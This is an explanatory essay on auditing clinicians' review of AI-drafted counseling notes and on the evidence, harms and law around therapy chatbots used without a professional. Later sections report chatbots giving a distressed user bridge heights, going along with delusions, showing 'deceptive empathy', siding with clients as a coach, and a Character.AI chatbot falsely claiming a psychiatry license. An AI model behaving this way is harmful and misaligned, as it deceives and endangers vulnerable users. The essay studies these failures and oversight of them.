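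Clinicians might catch more errors if they write down their own view before seeing the AI's. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* reports that physicians deferred more to an AI recommendation when they saw it before forming their own judgment, which is more direct evidence for this practice than the experiment with psychotherapy students. Rating the AI's recommendations might also help. A 2026 trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave half of its 72 physicians a reminder of ChatGPT's general accuracy and a colored rating of each recommendation, which the researchers calculated from the judgments of three other language models. With errors in three of six cases, the physicians who saw the ratings scored 7.6 points higher than the others. A clinic should test this approach before using it for notes, because Fox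 and colleagues found that language models were close to chance at detecting omissions. A draft that left out a client's suicide plan could therefore get a favorable rating.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomized trial in real clinics. Researchers trained a classifier to distinguish the notes of physicians who had AI assistance from the notes of those who didn't. It did little better than guessing, which is good evidence that the physicians with AI assistance weren't copying its output wholesale. But the researchers didn't plant errors, so the trial can't show how many the physicians would have caught.

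The best evidence on counselors concerns how they use drafts. Pham, Swaminathan and colleagues (2026), in *Benefits and Barriers to Human-AI Teaming for Crisis Counseling*, studied a WhatsApp crisis hotline in India whose counselors could ask software for a draft reply, then edit, send or discard it. Many counselors described editing drafts to adjust the tone or match their own style, and one complained that the software jumped to coping mechanisms "way too soon". The same counselor said it had also caught a detail the counselor missed, that a client's husband was absent. The software can therefore catch a reviewer's oversights too, which the planted-error experiments weren't designed to measure. Only 45% of counselors with less than six months' experience agreed that the software helped keep clients safe, compared with 85.7% of those with more than three years. These are opinions from a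 survey of 56 people, and the study didn't measure how many errors counselors caught.

### Whether clinicians lose the skill they need for review

Clinicians who have lost the skill to do a task can't reliably catch mistakes in it. The best-known evidence of such skill loss is a 2025 study of colonoscopy by Budzyń and colleagues. The AI in this study highlights possible growths on the screen. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that in colonoscopies performed without AI, the share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced AI to 22.4% afterwards. Because the study was observational, changes in patients or workload may explain some of the fall.

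A newer trial, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), didn't find the same thing. It followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 procedures before, during and after they used AI. Inexperienced doctors found polyps of at least 5 mm in 31.9% of procedures before AI, 39.5% with it and 36.3% after its removal. Once the team adjusted for differences between patients, the before and after figures were practically the same. Experienced doctors' results barely changed across the three phases.

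The Norwegian trial is somewhat reassuring, but it doesn't rule out a modest loss. For inexperienced doctors, the margin of error ran from about 21% lower odds of finding a polyp to 34% higher odds. In the last phase, two of the seven performed 17 or fewer procedures and another performed 25.

Either result is a weak guide to counseling, because finding polyps is a visual task with a clear target. A therapist who lets software draft her notes still practices listening in each session, but she may lose the habit of deciding which parts of the session matter. In the hotline study, 69.6% of surveyed counselors thought the software had improved their skills, but one worried about having no skills of her own when she moved from text to phone calls. Pham and colleagues didn't test skills with the software turned off.

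A clinic can cheaply check whether its counselors' unaided skills have declined. Once a month, each counselor could write one full note and one case formulation without AI, and a colleague could judge whether they are as good as the counselor's earlier work. This practice also keeps counselors able to work when the software fails.

### How many errors get through

A clinic can estimate the number of errors left after review with one formula:

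errors left = outputs × errors per output × (1 − catch rate)

Suppose a clinic produces 100 notes a month, each draft contains 0.3 serious errors on average (a deliberately high figure), and reviewers catch half of them. The drafts then contain 30 serious errors a month, and 15 remain in the signed notes. If reviewers catch 90%, only three remain. Over a year, that is 36 errors instead of 180.

A better scribe can achieve the same improvement. With a 50% catch rate, the clinic would get down to three errors a month if the scribe made 0.06 serious errors per note instead of 0.3. This assumes that reviewers stay equally alert, which they may not.

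An overall catch rate can also hide a serious weakness. Suppose 20 of the 30 errors are false statements, of which reviewers catch 90%, and 10 are omissions, of which they catch 30%. The overall rate is 70%, which sounds decent, but seven of the nine missed errors are omissions, and a covering colleague can't know to ask about the missing facts. The clinic should therefore calculate a separate catch rate for each type of error.

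### Planting errors in the clinic's own drafts

A clinic can estimate what share of errors its reviewers catch by running a small version of the experiments above. The reviewer has to remember the session, so old notes about another clinician's clients won't work. Altering drafts about real clients is also risky, because a planted error could harm the client if someone forgets to remove it.

Staged sessions avoid both problems. A colleague plays a client from a script that contains facts worth recording, such as a medication change and a past suicide plan. The scribe drafts the note as usual, and a third person introduces errors before the counselor sees it. She then reviews it along with her other drafts, in her usual time. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* used a similar method, with errors scripted in advance, but it tested the scribes rather than the reviewers.

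The planted errors should resemble those scribes make. A set of ten might include four omissions, two reversed denials, a wrong dose, a remark attributed to the wrong speaker, a plan recorded as already done and a record of a safety check that never took place. The clinic should also count the correct statements that the reviewer removes. Otherwise, a reviewer who deletes every doubtful sentence could score well while producing useless notes.

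Staff should know that the clinic runs these tests, but not which sessions it will use. Counselors will recognize a colleague playing a client and will probably read those drafts more carefully, so the measured catch rate will be somewhat too high. Secret tests would be worse for morale and could damage confidence in the tool. In *CAIA in Practice* (2026), a field study of AI support for email counseling, errors in the generated content quickly undermined trust.

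If the reviewers catch 7 of 10 planted errors, the estimated catch rate is 70%, but the 95% confidence interval, the range of true rates reasonably consistent with this result, runs from about 35% to 93%. Of the clinic's 30 draft errors a month, between 2 and 20 could be getting through. If the reviewers catch 28 of 40 instead, the estimate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to 53% to 83%. Both intervals assume that each error is an independent test. If one tired counselor reviewed half of them, the real uncertainty is greater.

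Ten errors are still worth planting. A clinic that catches two of ten has learned that its review is poor, whatever the exact figure.

### What sixty clean notes prove

Planted errors test how well clinicians review drafts. To find out how many real errors reach the record, someone other than the clinician who signed the notes has to compare a random sample of them with their recordings or transcripts, where clients have agreed to that use. Checking the original drafts as well gives a second estimate of the catch rate. If the drafts contained 12 serious errors and the signed notes still contain four, the reviewers caught eight of the 12. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, physicians rated each error from 0 to 5 by the harm it could do if nobody corrected it, which is a useful way to define "serious".

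If she checks 60 signed notes and finds no serious error, other notes may still contain some. If 5% of all the clinic's notes had a serious error, a random sample of 60 would contain none about 4.6% of the time. So she can be roughly 95% confident that the true share is below 5%, which at 100 notes a month still allows up to five notes with serious errors. A shortcut for this calculation is the rule of three, which says that after no errors in n notes, the upper 95% limit on the error rate is about 3/n.

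This assumes that she would have recognized every error. If she finds only 70% of them herself, the limit rises to about 7%.

The sample provides much weaker evidence about the notes that matter most. Perhaps only six of the 60 come from sessions in which a client talked about suicide. Even if the clinic finds no errors in those six, the rate of serious errors in such notes could be as high as 39%. The clinic should therefore check extra notes from high-risk sessions and report the results separately, since mixing them into the main sample would distort the overall rate.

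A clean sample is also evidence only about the version of the software that produced it, so the count has to start again after a vendor changes the model. Checking 60 notes at ten minutes each takes ten hours, which a small practice could spread over three months. A solo counselor could exchange samples with a colleague if her clients' consent and her contracts allow it.

### Warning signs in the logs

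Sampling is slow, but most software also records when someone opened a draft, what changed and when it was signed. A manager can use these records to decide which reviews to check first, though the records can't prove that a review was good.

| Sign | What may be wrong | How it can mislead | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval within seconds | Nobody read the draft | The counselor may have read it earlier in another window, and a draft open for ten minutes may only mean she was on the phone | Ask her how she reviews, then check five of those notes against the recording |
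| Many approvals in the same minute | She signed a batch without reading | She may have reviewed each note after its session and saved the signatures for the evening | Remove the "approve all" button and leave time after each session |
| Almost no edits | She accepts whatever the scribe writes | The drafts may be good, or her one small edit may have fixed the only dangerous error | Plant errors, and compare her edits with those of colleagues who use the same template |
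| No rejections | She no longer considers refusing a draft | Some software doesn't record it when a clinician deletes a draft and writes her own note | Record deletions, and ask to see a recent suggestion she turned down |

A clinic can calculate a rough minimum review time. At 240 words a minute, reading a 300-word note takes 75 seconds. *For the record* reports that editing a draft took an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. If a counselor approves a note after 12 seconds, they probably didn't read the whole draft, unless they had already read it elsewhere.

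Edit rates are particularly easy to misread. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that a similarity score for a whole note doesn't show what the clinician changed. Replacing "denies suicidal thoughts" with "reports suicidal thoughts" hardly changes the score, even though the correction is critical to the patient's safety. The amount of editing also varies by section, specialty and document, according to *Clinicians' rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes*, so a single target edit rate would make little sense.

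A high edit rate doesn't prove that clinicians check drafts carefully. In one study, when hotline counselors substantially edited a draft, they removed questions in 55% of cases and expressions of empathy in 33.5%. Many of those edits probably concerned style or timing. The same study doesn't show that counselors accepted most drafts, because the 70.5% of 94,209 messages that Pham and colleagues set aside include both drafts that counselors rejected and drafts they barely changed.

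Rejection rates also need to be compared with how many drafts would go unused whatever their quality. Audit logs for 75 health professionals in New York showed that they used only 19.4% of AI-drafted replies, according to *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025). The software drafted a reply to every message, including the 80% that nobody answered, so the low rate is weak evidence of strict review. A psychologist who uses all of her AI scribe's drafts may be no less careful than those professionals, since she has to file a note after every session and they didn't have to answer every message.

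If managers turn these signs into targets, staff will meet them without reviewing any better. A counselor who knows that the clinic flags approvals under a minute can leave the draft open for longer without reading it, and if the clinic requires an edit, she can change a comma. It would be better for the software to ask for separate confirmation of the sentences that could do the most harm, which *Artificial intelligence in the psychologist's toolkit* recommends for "clinically consequential content". Clinicians will also confirm these without thinking if the software asks about every sentence, so it should ask about no more than two or three per note.

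### When to suspend a tool

A clinic should choose its limits before it sees the results, because after a bad month it will find reasons to continue. The following limits are suggestions that a small clinic could apply, and no research has established them as the right ones:

- If a false or missing statement about suicide, violence or medication reaches a signed note because of the tool, clinicians write that section themselves in all notes until someone knows how the error got through.
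- If reviewers catch fewer than 7 of 10 planted serious errors, the clinic stops using the tool for notes until it has changed the review and passed a new test. With 7 or 8, it continues but repeats the test within a month.
- If 60 randomly chosen signed notes contain two or more serious errors, the clinic stops using the tool and checks other recent notes for the same problem.

Good reviewers would rarely fall below the second limit. If the true catch rate is 90%, the chance of catching fewer than seven errors is about 1%. But a clinic with a true rate of only 50% would still catch seven or more about 17% of the time, so a result of seven calls for another test. The third limit would flag a clinic with serious errors in 5% of its notes about 81% of the time, and would falsely flag a clinic with errors in 1% about 12% of the time.

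One named person needs the authority to suspend the tool without asking whoever bought it, and any counselor should be free to stop using it the same day. During a suspension, counselors write notes by hand, so the clinic has to book fewer sessions. If the clinic can't do that for two weeks, it depends on the tool too much to oversee it properly.

### The argument that oversight rules protect the tool

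Ben Green, a scholar of algorithms and government, thinks that rules requiring human oversight can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he surveyed 41 policies and argued that people generally can't provide the oversight these policies require, because they defer to bad advice and override good advice. He argued that the policies then make flawed algorithms look acceptable, since an agency can answer any criticism by pointing to the human in charge.

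Suppose a clinic's counselors make 0.1 serious errors per note when they write by hand, or 10 a month. The clinic buys the scribe that makes 0.3 per note, or 30 a month, and everyone considers it safe because a professional reviews every draft. If the review catches half of these errors, the formula gives 15 a month that still reach the record, which leaves clients worse off than before.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the human operator of an automated system to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. After an accident, the operator may take the blame although she had little control, while the technology's reputation survives. One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009 after its autopilot disconnected and pilots with little practice in flying by hand at high altitude lost control. A counselor would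 be in a similar position if her clinic gave her four minutes to review each note and then disciplined her for missing an incorrect sentence.

Green wants institutions to justify using an algorithm at all and to show evidence that their form of oversight works before they rely on it. He doesn't propose leaving algorithms unsupervised, and removing the reviewer wouldn't improve the tool. Even the physicians in Biro's experiment, who missed two thirds of the faulty drafts, corrected some errors that would otherwise have reached patients. A clinic roughly meets Green's standard if it compares its scribe with handwritten notes and measures the share of errors its clinicians catch. Legislatures fall short of it when they require "review and approval" without defining the phrase.

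Green wrote about government algorithms, many of which score people the official hardly knows, so his objection is weaker for a counselor's notes on a client she knows than for the intake screening of strangers. Sterz and colleagues are more hopeful about oversight in general, because an organization can try to meet the conditions they list. Their argument and Green's are compatible if the organization has to prove that it has met those conditions.

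The reply to Elish is that clients need someone who is answerable. If Daniel's note says he never planned suicide, he should be able to complain to a person with a license. Few people would want a rule that let everyone blame the software. But this justifies holding a counselor responsible only for what she controls, which may not include the deleted audio or the length of her breaks.

An audit can help show whether missed errors are due to the reviewer or the schedule. If reviewers catch 9 of 10 planted errors with eight minutes per note but only 4 of 10 with four minutes, and the clinic keeps the shorter schedule, there is a written record that the clinic accepted the risk. The same record could hurt a counselor, because a plaintiff's lawyer might ask for the test in which she missed six errors. Before testing starts, the clinic should get legal advice on how to keep the results, and it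 should report them for the whole team unless one person needs help. Otherwise counselors have good reason to avoid the tests or to check the test drafts far more closely than real ones.

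## AI counseling without a professional

In stand-alone use, AI counsels a person and no professional is responsible for what it says. Daniel, for example, can describe his panic to a chatbot at two in the morning and follow its advice without telling anyone. Such use is already common. According to RAPS's *Medical groups make recommendations*, 48.7% of US respondents with a mental health condition said in a recent survey that they had used a language model for psychological support in the past year. The planted-error experiments showed that clinicians miss many errors in AI output, which raises the question of how much Daniel loses when no clinician is involved.

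### Trials of therapy chatbots

Dartmouth researchers ran the best-known trial, which tested Therabot, a generative chatbot they had built to deliver CBT. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, generalized anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to four weeks with Therabot or to a waiting list (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, 2025, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). Depression scores on the PHQ-9, which runs from 0 to 27, fell by an average of 6.13 points with Therabot and 2.63 without it, according to The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. Anxiety and weight concerns also improved more with Therabot, each by about 0.8 standard deviations.

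Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) reports that depression symptoms fell by an average of 51% among people using Therabot. But people on the waiting list improved too, so the 3.5-point difference between the groups is a fairer measure. *The Potential for Large Language Models in Eating Disorder Care* adds that participants in the eating disorder group were at risk but had no established disorder, so the trial doesn't show that Therabot can treat one.

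Trained staff also supervised Therabot, checking every reply after it was sent and contacting the participant if a reply was inappropriate. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct Therabot's replies, such as when it gave medical advice. About 100 people sent an average of 260 messages each, so if Therabot answered each message once, staff corrected roughly one reply in 2,000. That rate is low, but it includes only the mistakes that staff noticed.

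The trial therefore tested a supervised chatbot, so it can't show what would have happened without supervision. ScienceBlog quotes Michael Heinz, the trial's lead author, as saying that "no generative AI agent is ready to operate fully autonomously in mental health".

A smaller trial came closer to stand-alone use. Kuta, Novak and colleagues (2026), in *Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot*, assigned 147 adults who weren't in psychiatric treatment to a therapy chatbot called ChatMind, ordinary ChatGPT or no chatbot. After three weeks, PHQ-9 depression scores had fallen by 0.47 standard deviations more with ChatMind, and 0.44 more with ChatGPT, than with no chatbot. Neither chatbot had a significant effect on anxiety, well-being or a second depression scale, and ChatMind didn't significantly outperform ChatGPT on any measure. With 44 people in one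 chatbot group and 60 in the other, the researchers could easily have missed a modest difference.

The team reported no safety incidents, but for the people who used ChatGPT, it relied on the tool's built-in safeguards. Even if the researchers had noticed every incident, finding none among 104 people is compatible, by the rule of three, with serious harm to nearly 3% of users.

Pooled results suggest smaller benefits than the Therabot trial. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots* combined ten studies of depression, with 1,301 participants, and found an effect of 0.40 standard deviations. For anxiety, the effect across eight studies was practically zero. *The use of chatbots as interventions for mental health conditions* summarizes an analysis of 18 studies, which found effects of 0.26 standard deviations for depression and 0.19 for anxiety. With an effect of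 0.26, a randomly chosen chatbot user would be less depressed than a randomly chosen non-user about 57% of the time. Kuta and colleagues point out that such analyses have mixed generative chatbots with older, scripted ones, so neither analysis gives a good estimate for today's products.

One study compared AI directly with human therapists on technique, but not on results. Limbic, the maker of the English self-referral chatbot, recruited 227 people with concerns such as low mood or worry, according to the consultancy Innolitics in *Early Lessons on What It Takes to Get a Generative AI-Enabled Medical Device* (2026). Each person had one session with a licensed CBT therapist, a language model on its own, or the same model inside Limbic's software for safety checks and clinical reasoning. Twenty-two clinicians rated the transcripts without knowing who or what had conducted the session. Limbic's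 version averaged 4.5 on a standard scale of CBT skill, compared with 3.2 for the models on their own. It also outscored the human therapists.

Therapists who assume clients will always be able to tell the difference should take this seriously. However, the participants had reported no risk of self-harm, and nobody measured whether they got better. Conducting one skilled session with a volunteer is also very different from treating someone for six months.

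### Inappropriate and unethical replies

A chatbot that helps most of its users can still say something dangerous to a few. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers* (2025), Jared Moore and colleagues tested language models and commercial therapy bots against standards drawn from therapy guidelines. Some replies went along with a user's delusion. When a user who had just lost his job asked about tall bridges, one therapy bot expressed sympathy and gave him the height of a bridge. The models also showed more stigma toward alcohol dependence and schizophrenia than toward depression.

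Zainab Iftikhar and colleagues, in *How LLM Counselors Violate Ethical Standards in Mental Health Practice* (2025), worked with seven peer counselors and three licensed psychologists and identified 15 kinds of ethical violation in AI counseling sessions. These include poor handling of crises and "deceptive empathy", in which the model implies feelings it doesn't have. The list is useful for deciding what to test, but it doesn't show how often users encounter each problem.

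Both teams tested models that companies have since replaced, so these failures may not occur in the models people use now. The favorable trials are also out of date. Kuta's participants talked to GPT-4o in the winter of 2024 to 2025, and Limbic's study used GPT-4 and Llama 3, among others. Anyone who uses these studies to recommend or condemn a chatbot released in 2026 is guessing that it behaves like the older models.

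More recent evidence comes from Grow Therapy, a US company that connects clients with therapists and offers clients an AI coach between sessions. Scult, Havlik and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Oversight for AI in Mental Health*, describe 352,649 conversations with the coach over about ten months. Three of the five authors work for the company. Clinicians who reviewed a sample found that the coach tended to take the client's side in conflicts with other people. The longer it retained a client's version of events, the more it echoed that version, so the team cut how much earlier conversation the model could use. Scult and colleagues report that this reduced the problem but do not say by how much.

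They also report that clients' language became more positive or hopeful by the end of 61.9% of conversations. A second language model made that judgment, and there was no comparison group. The fault that the clinicians found could also raise this figure, since a client who is told that his wife is entirely to blame may well sound more positive by the end.

### Assessing a client and noticing what he leaves out

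A professional decides what the problem is before treating it. Daniel's counselor can ask whether a doctor has checked his thyroid, since an overactive one can cause symptoms much like panic. She can recognize when he needs a kind of help she doesn't offer. A chatbot can ask the same questions, but when it is used alone, nobody checks whether it did or whether it understood his answers. None of the trials tested this. Limbic's raters judged how well the AI conducted a session, and Flathers's audit gave chatbots the diagnosis in the clinician's version of each case.

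Limbic's supervised telephone service excludes people with suicidal thoughts, psychotic disorders, dementia or eating disorders, and people over 80 who show signs of frailty. People in all of these groups may use a general chatbot, which can't reliably identify them. This is good evidence that someone has to decide who should use a chatbot, though not that only a licensed clinician can do it.

A professional may notice what a client leaves out, such as a brother he never mentions when he talks about the rest of his family. It is hard to say how much this adds. *Paranoid Android*, an account of an FDA meeting by the law firm Arnall Golden Gregory, includes the objection that chatbots can't observe nonverbal cues. Therapists often miss such cues too, or read too much into them, and no trial has measured how many clients benefit because a therapist noticed one.

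Some evidence also favors the chatbot. Kuta and colleagues cite research in which people who thought they were talking to a computer were more willing to express sadness and less afraid of being judged. Miriam, who hid an assault from her counselor, might have told a chatbot about it on the first night. But the chatbot would have had to recognize why the assault mattered, and Miriam would still have had to tell someone else before anyone could adjust her treatment.

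### Responding to danger

If a client tells a counselor that he intends to kill himself tonight, she can call him, ask a relative to stay with him, or arrange an emergency assessment. A stand-alone chatbot can usually only urge him to seek help himself. The Therabot trial shows how often the need arises, with 15 safety interventions among about 100 users. It doesn't show that the interventions prevented harm, because nobody went without them.

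In Grow's system, a second language model checks each message for signs of danger. When it detects a serious risk, the software pauses the conversation, displays the number of the 988 crisis line and alerts the client's therapist so that she can act. A stand-alone product could take the first two steps but has no therapist to alert.

Such detectors can both miss real risks and raise false alarms. Grow's reviewers found that the system was unnecessarily sending people with panic-like symptoms to crisis resources, so Daniel could have been among the clients it cut off mid-conversation. Limbic's risk detector had an F1 score of 0.69, a measure that combines the share of real risks it finds with the share of its alarms that are correct. If those two shares were equal, it would miss 31% of risks. A detector could also get this score if it missed no risks but nearly half of its alarms were false.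 A buyer should therefore ask for the two figures separately, starting with the miss rate.

The advantage of having a professional also shrinks at night. If Daniel's counselor is asleep at two in the morning, an alert in her software does little for him until she wakes up. The crisis line may be more useful then, and a stand-alone chatbot can also refer him to it.

### Confidentiality and continuity

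A licensed counselor has a legal duty to keep Daniel's secrets, and US courts recognize a privilege that usually protects what he tells her in therapy. What he tells a chatbot isn't privileged merely because the conversation resembles therapy. HIPAA usually doesn't apply to a consumer chatbot company, whose obligations depend mostly on its privacy policy and general consumer law. These legal differences don't prove that a counselor's vendor stores data more safely than a large chatbot company does.

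The bankruptcy of Character.AI, a platform where people talk to AI characters, raised the question of how to protect such conversations when a company fails. In *Delaware Joins States Seeking Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the radio station WGMD reported that Delaware and more than 20 other states wanted safeguards for private chats in any sale of the company's assets. Sullivan reported in *Character.AI Gets Ch. 11 Ombudsman To Protect Data Privacy* (2026) that a judge approved a privacy ombudsman on 17 November, with the narrower role the company had proposed rather than the broader one the states wanted.

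A bankruptcy, or an update that changes how the chatbot talks, can also end a relationship that a user has come to depend on. A counselor who closes her practice has a professional duty to help clients find other care and to arrange for their records, but she may still move away, fall ill or stop accepting Daniel's insurance. Therabot's users reported a bond with it similar to what outpatients report with therapists. The trial followed them for only eight weeks, so it provides no evidence about the value of either kind of continuity over a year.

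### Duty of care, discipline and lawsuits

The law requires Daniel's counselor to treat him with the care expected of her profession. If she doesn't, he can complain to a licensing board, which can suspend her, or he can sue her, and her malpractice insurer may pay. A chatbot has no license, so anyone who wants redress has to pursue the company. Several states ban or restrict AI therapy, and Utah requires mental health chatbots to disclose that they are AI. Officials have also begun to use older laws.

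On 1 May 2026, Pennsylvania asked a state court to stop Character Technologies, which runs Character.AI, from practicing medicine without a license. Levy (2026) reported for the Associated Press in *Pennsylvania sues Character.AI* that a chatbot had allegedly told a state investigator it was a "doctor of psychiatry" licensed in the state. According to Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI Sued by Pennsylvania for Unlawful Medical Practice*, the chatbot also claimed to have attended medical school and practiced for seven years. The Shapiro Administration says in its announcement that the chatbot gave an invalid license number.

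The company declined to comment on the case but told Bloomberg Government that its characters are fictional and that every chat carries a disclaimer telling users not to rely on them for professional advice. That defense is weaker when a character gives out a license number than when it is obviously fictional, like a wizard. The disclaimer is unlikely to protect a confused or desperate user if the character contradicts it.

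The law Pennsylvania relies on allows a court to stop unlicensed practice without proof that it injured any particular person, as the Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) explains. The state can therefore act before anyone dies. But an injunction wouldn't compensate a user, and a case based on false credentials may not apply to a chatbot that gives the same advice without claiming credentials. The suit was still pending on 18 August (Nath, Quinn and Humphries, *AI Chatbot's Medical Claims Highlight Enforcement Risks*, 2026).

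Families have sued after harm occurred. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google in federal court in Florida in October 2024 over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer. A filing of 7 January 2026 showed that she had reached an agreement with the defendants, according to Duffy's CNN report, *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The defendants also settled four other cases. Nolan (2026), in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides*, described the agreement as "in principle". The court dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to finalize the settlement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026).

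The judge allowed most of Garcia's claims to proceed in 2025, so chatbot companies can't assume that courts will dismiss such cases. But because the parties settled, no jury decided whether Character.AI was responsible for Setzer's death. These cases are also a weak guide to how a court would treat a product designed for therapy, because Character.AI sells entertainment and companionship.

The company's bankruptcy exposes another weakness of relying on lawsuits. Bankruptcy generally pauses private suits, and a family with a new claim may have to compete with other creditors for the remaining money. An exception lets governments continue cases that enforce public safety laws, so Pennsylvania may be able to proceed with its case.

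Some legislators would rather prevent these conversations altogether. Deutschlandfunk Nova's *Chatbots für Minderjährige beschränkt* reports that New York has barred chatbots from asking minors about their feelings or state of mind, and from pretending to have feelings or a real relationship with a child. A chatbot could hardly offer therapy to teenagers under these rules. If the ban on questions has no safety exception, it might also stop the chatbot from asking whether they are in danger.

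### Partly supervised chatbots

Many products fall between stand-alone use and use with a clinician taking part in every exchange. They differ mainly in who would learn about a harmful reply, and how soon.

| Arrangement | Who learns of a harmful reply | What oversight it has |
|---|---|---|
| Exercise app that a therapist recommends | Only the client, unless he mentions it | The therapist chooses the app, decides whether it suits him and asks about it later |
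| Chatbot whose transcripts the therapist reads later | The therapist, perhaps days afterwards | She can correct the advice, though he may already have followed it |
| Chatbot with a clinician on call | A clinician, within minutes if the software detects the problem | The clinician can contact the client or take over |
| Device authorized by the FDA | Depends on how the clinic uses it | The agency has reviewed the maker's evidence and can require monitoring |

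An app that offers exercises has the least supervision but often needs the least, because the content of something like a breathing exercise is fixed. Kuta and colleagues cite evidence that apps used between sessions can make ordinary treatment for depression and anxiety more effective. A generative chatbot could produce any reply, so recommending one without ever looking at a conversation is barely different from stand-alone use.

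Grow's coach falls between the second and third arrangements. Therapists can read their clients' conversations, get alerts and switch the coach off for one client or all of them. Licensed psychologists and social workers employed for quality checks also read a sample, including safety events, conversations that software gave low scores, unusually long ones and some chosen at random. Scult and colleagues argue that having clinicians review every reply wouldn't work at this scale, because reviewers' attention to rare errors soon fades.

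The argument against human review holds for live approval, which would make a client wait for each answer. It is weaker for transcripts that a client's own therapist reads later. More than half of the 25,000 therapists in the network have at least one client who uses the AI coach. The coach had 352,649 conversations in ten months, or fewer than three per month for each of 12,500 therapists. Some therapists have many heavy users and would have more to read, but most could probably read every conversation if the company paid them for the time.

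The software that the company uses to choose conversations for review can also miss poor ones. Reviewers confirmed poor quality about four times as often in conversations that the software had flagged as in the others, but the paper doesn't give the rates. If the software flagged 100 of 1,000 conversations, and 20% of those and 5% of the rest were poor, reviewers who read only the flagged ones would find 20 poor conversations and miss 45. A random sample is therefore essential, and a clinic should ask how large it is.

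Limbic's telephone service, Unpacked, is a chatbot with a clinician on call. Since August 2026, Medicare patients with depression have been able to phone an AI voice for twenty-minute CBT sessions. According to Innolitics, clinicians employed by Limbic review sessions and results, receive safety alerts in real time, and can change or take over the treatment. Having a clinician on call helps only if the software recognizes danger and alerts her, or if the client asks for her.

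### The FDA's position

The FDA regulates a chatbot as a medical device if its maker intends it to diagnose or treat a condition. Authorization means the agency has judged the maker's evidence sufficient for a stated use, but a clinician may still play no part in the conversation. Rejoyn, a prescription app for adults with depression, has FDA clearance, but it delivers a six-week program of set exercises and lessons for use alongside antidepressants, according to WebJosh's *FDA clears first digital treatment for depression*. Its clearance doesn't show that the agency would accept a chatbot that composes its own replies.

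As of November 2025, the FDA had authorized more than 1,200 AI devices, none of them for mental health, according to the legal news site Mondaq. An FDA advisory committee met that month to discuss generative AI in mental health devices. Its chair said the meeting wouldn't focus on broadly available AI tools, according to the FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), so the discussion largely left out ChatGPT and similar products, which many people use for support. RAPS's *FDA questions on GenAI-enabled chatbots* reports that advisers were wary of high-risk patients using therapy chatbots without clinician oversight, and of selling the chatbots over the counter.

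The FDA still has no settled rules for these devices. On 18 August 2026 it published a discussion paper with 26 questions, which is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz, 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*). One idea in the paper is to evaluate generative AI somewhat as regulators evaluate clinicians, by testing its competence (RAPS, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). The comparison helps in designing tests, but a newly qualified counselor also practices under supervision and answers to a board for years afterwards. For a device, the closest equivalent is monitoring after it goes on sale.

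According to Unpacked, the FDA hasn't authorized Limbic's generative AI device, but a pilot program called TEMPO lets the company offer it while collecting evidence for an application. As far as Innolitics can tell, it is the first such device to do substantial clinical work on the US market. The program gets treatment to people sooner, but early patients take on risks that a longer trial might have revealed. That seems a reasonable tradeoff when clinicians are watching and high-risk patients are excluded. It would be much harder to defend for an unsupervised chatbot open to anyone.

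### The case for using AI alone

The case for stand-alone use doesn't require a chatbot to be as good as a therapist, because many people would otherwise get no help at all. Kuta and colleagues cite estimates that fewer than half of adults with mental illness get any treatment, even in high-income countries, and that waits average more than three months. Nearly 75% of Therabot's users had no other treatment during the trial. For people like them, the right comparison is a waiting list, and Therabot did better than that.

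The shortage is a good reason to offer chatbots but a weaker reason to leave their replies unread. If a staff member needs 30 seconds to check a reply, checking one person's 260 replies takes a little over two hours. Four weekly 50-minute therapy sessions take three hours and twenty minutes, so using a chatbot and checking every reply saves only about a third of the staff time. Checking a tenth of the replies takes 13 minutes, which a health service too short of staff to offer therapy may still be able to spare.

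Cost is a stronger argument, since a private session often costs more than $100 and many chatbots are free. In Kuta's trial, only one depression measure improved, and ordinary ChatGPT provided most of that benefit. But a company that earns money from attention or subscriptions has a reason to keep people talking, whereas a good therapist tries to help her clients until they no longer need her. Nobody in these trials used a chatbot long enough to show whether that difference matters.

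Some of Therabot's users started conversations late at night, when no therapist would have been available. That helps someone awake with ordinary worries, but it might help Daniel less. If he asks a chatbot for comfort each time his heart races, he may never learn that the panic passes without reassurance. His counselor could spot that habit only if she knew he was using the chatbot.

The argument from shame is the hardest for supporters of oversight to answer. Some people will tell a machine what they would never tell a person, and they may stop if they know a therapist can read it. Oversight could then prevent the conversations in which it would be most useful. A service could reduce this risk by letting clients keep ordinary chats private, alerting a clinician to serious danger, and explaining this clearly before the first message. Clients would still lose some privacy, and clinicians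 wouldn't see everything.

For an adult with mild depression who can't get other help, the evidence supports trying a chatbot for a few weeks, with modest expectations. It doesn't support relying on a chatbot alone for suicidal thoughts, psychosis or an eating disorder, which are among the conditions Limbic excludes even with clinicians watching.

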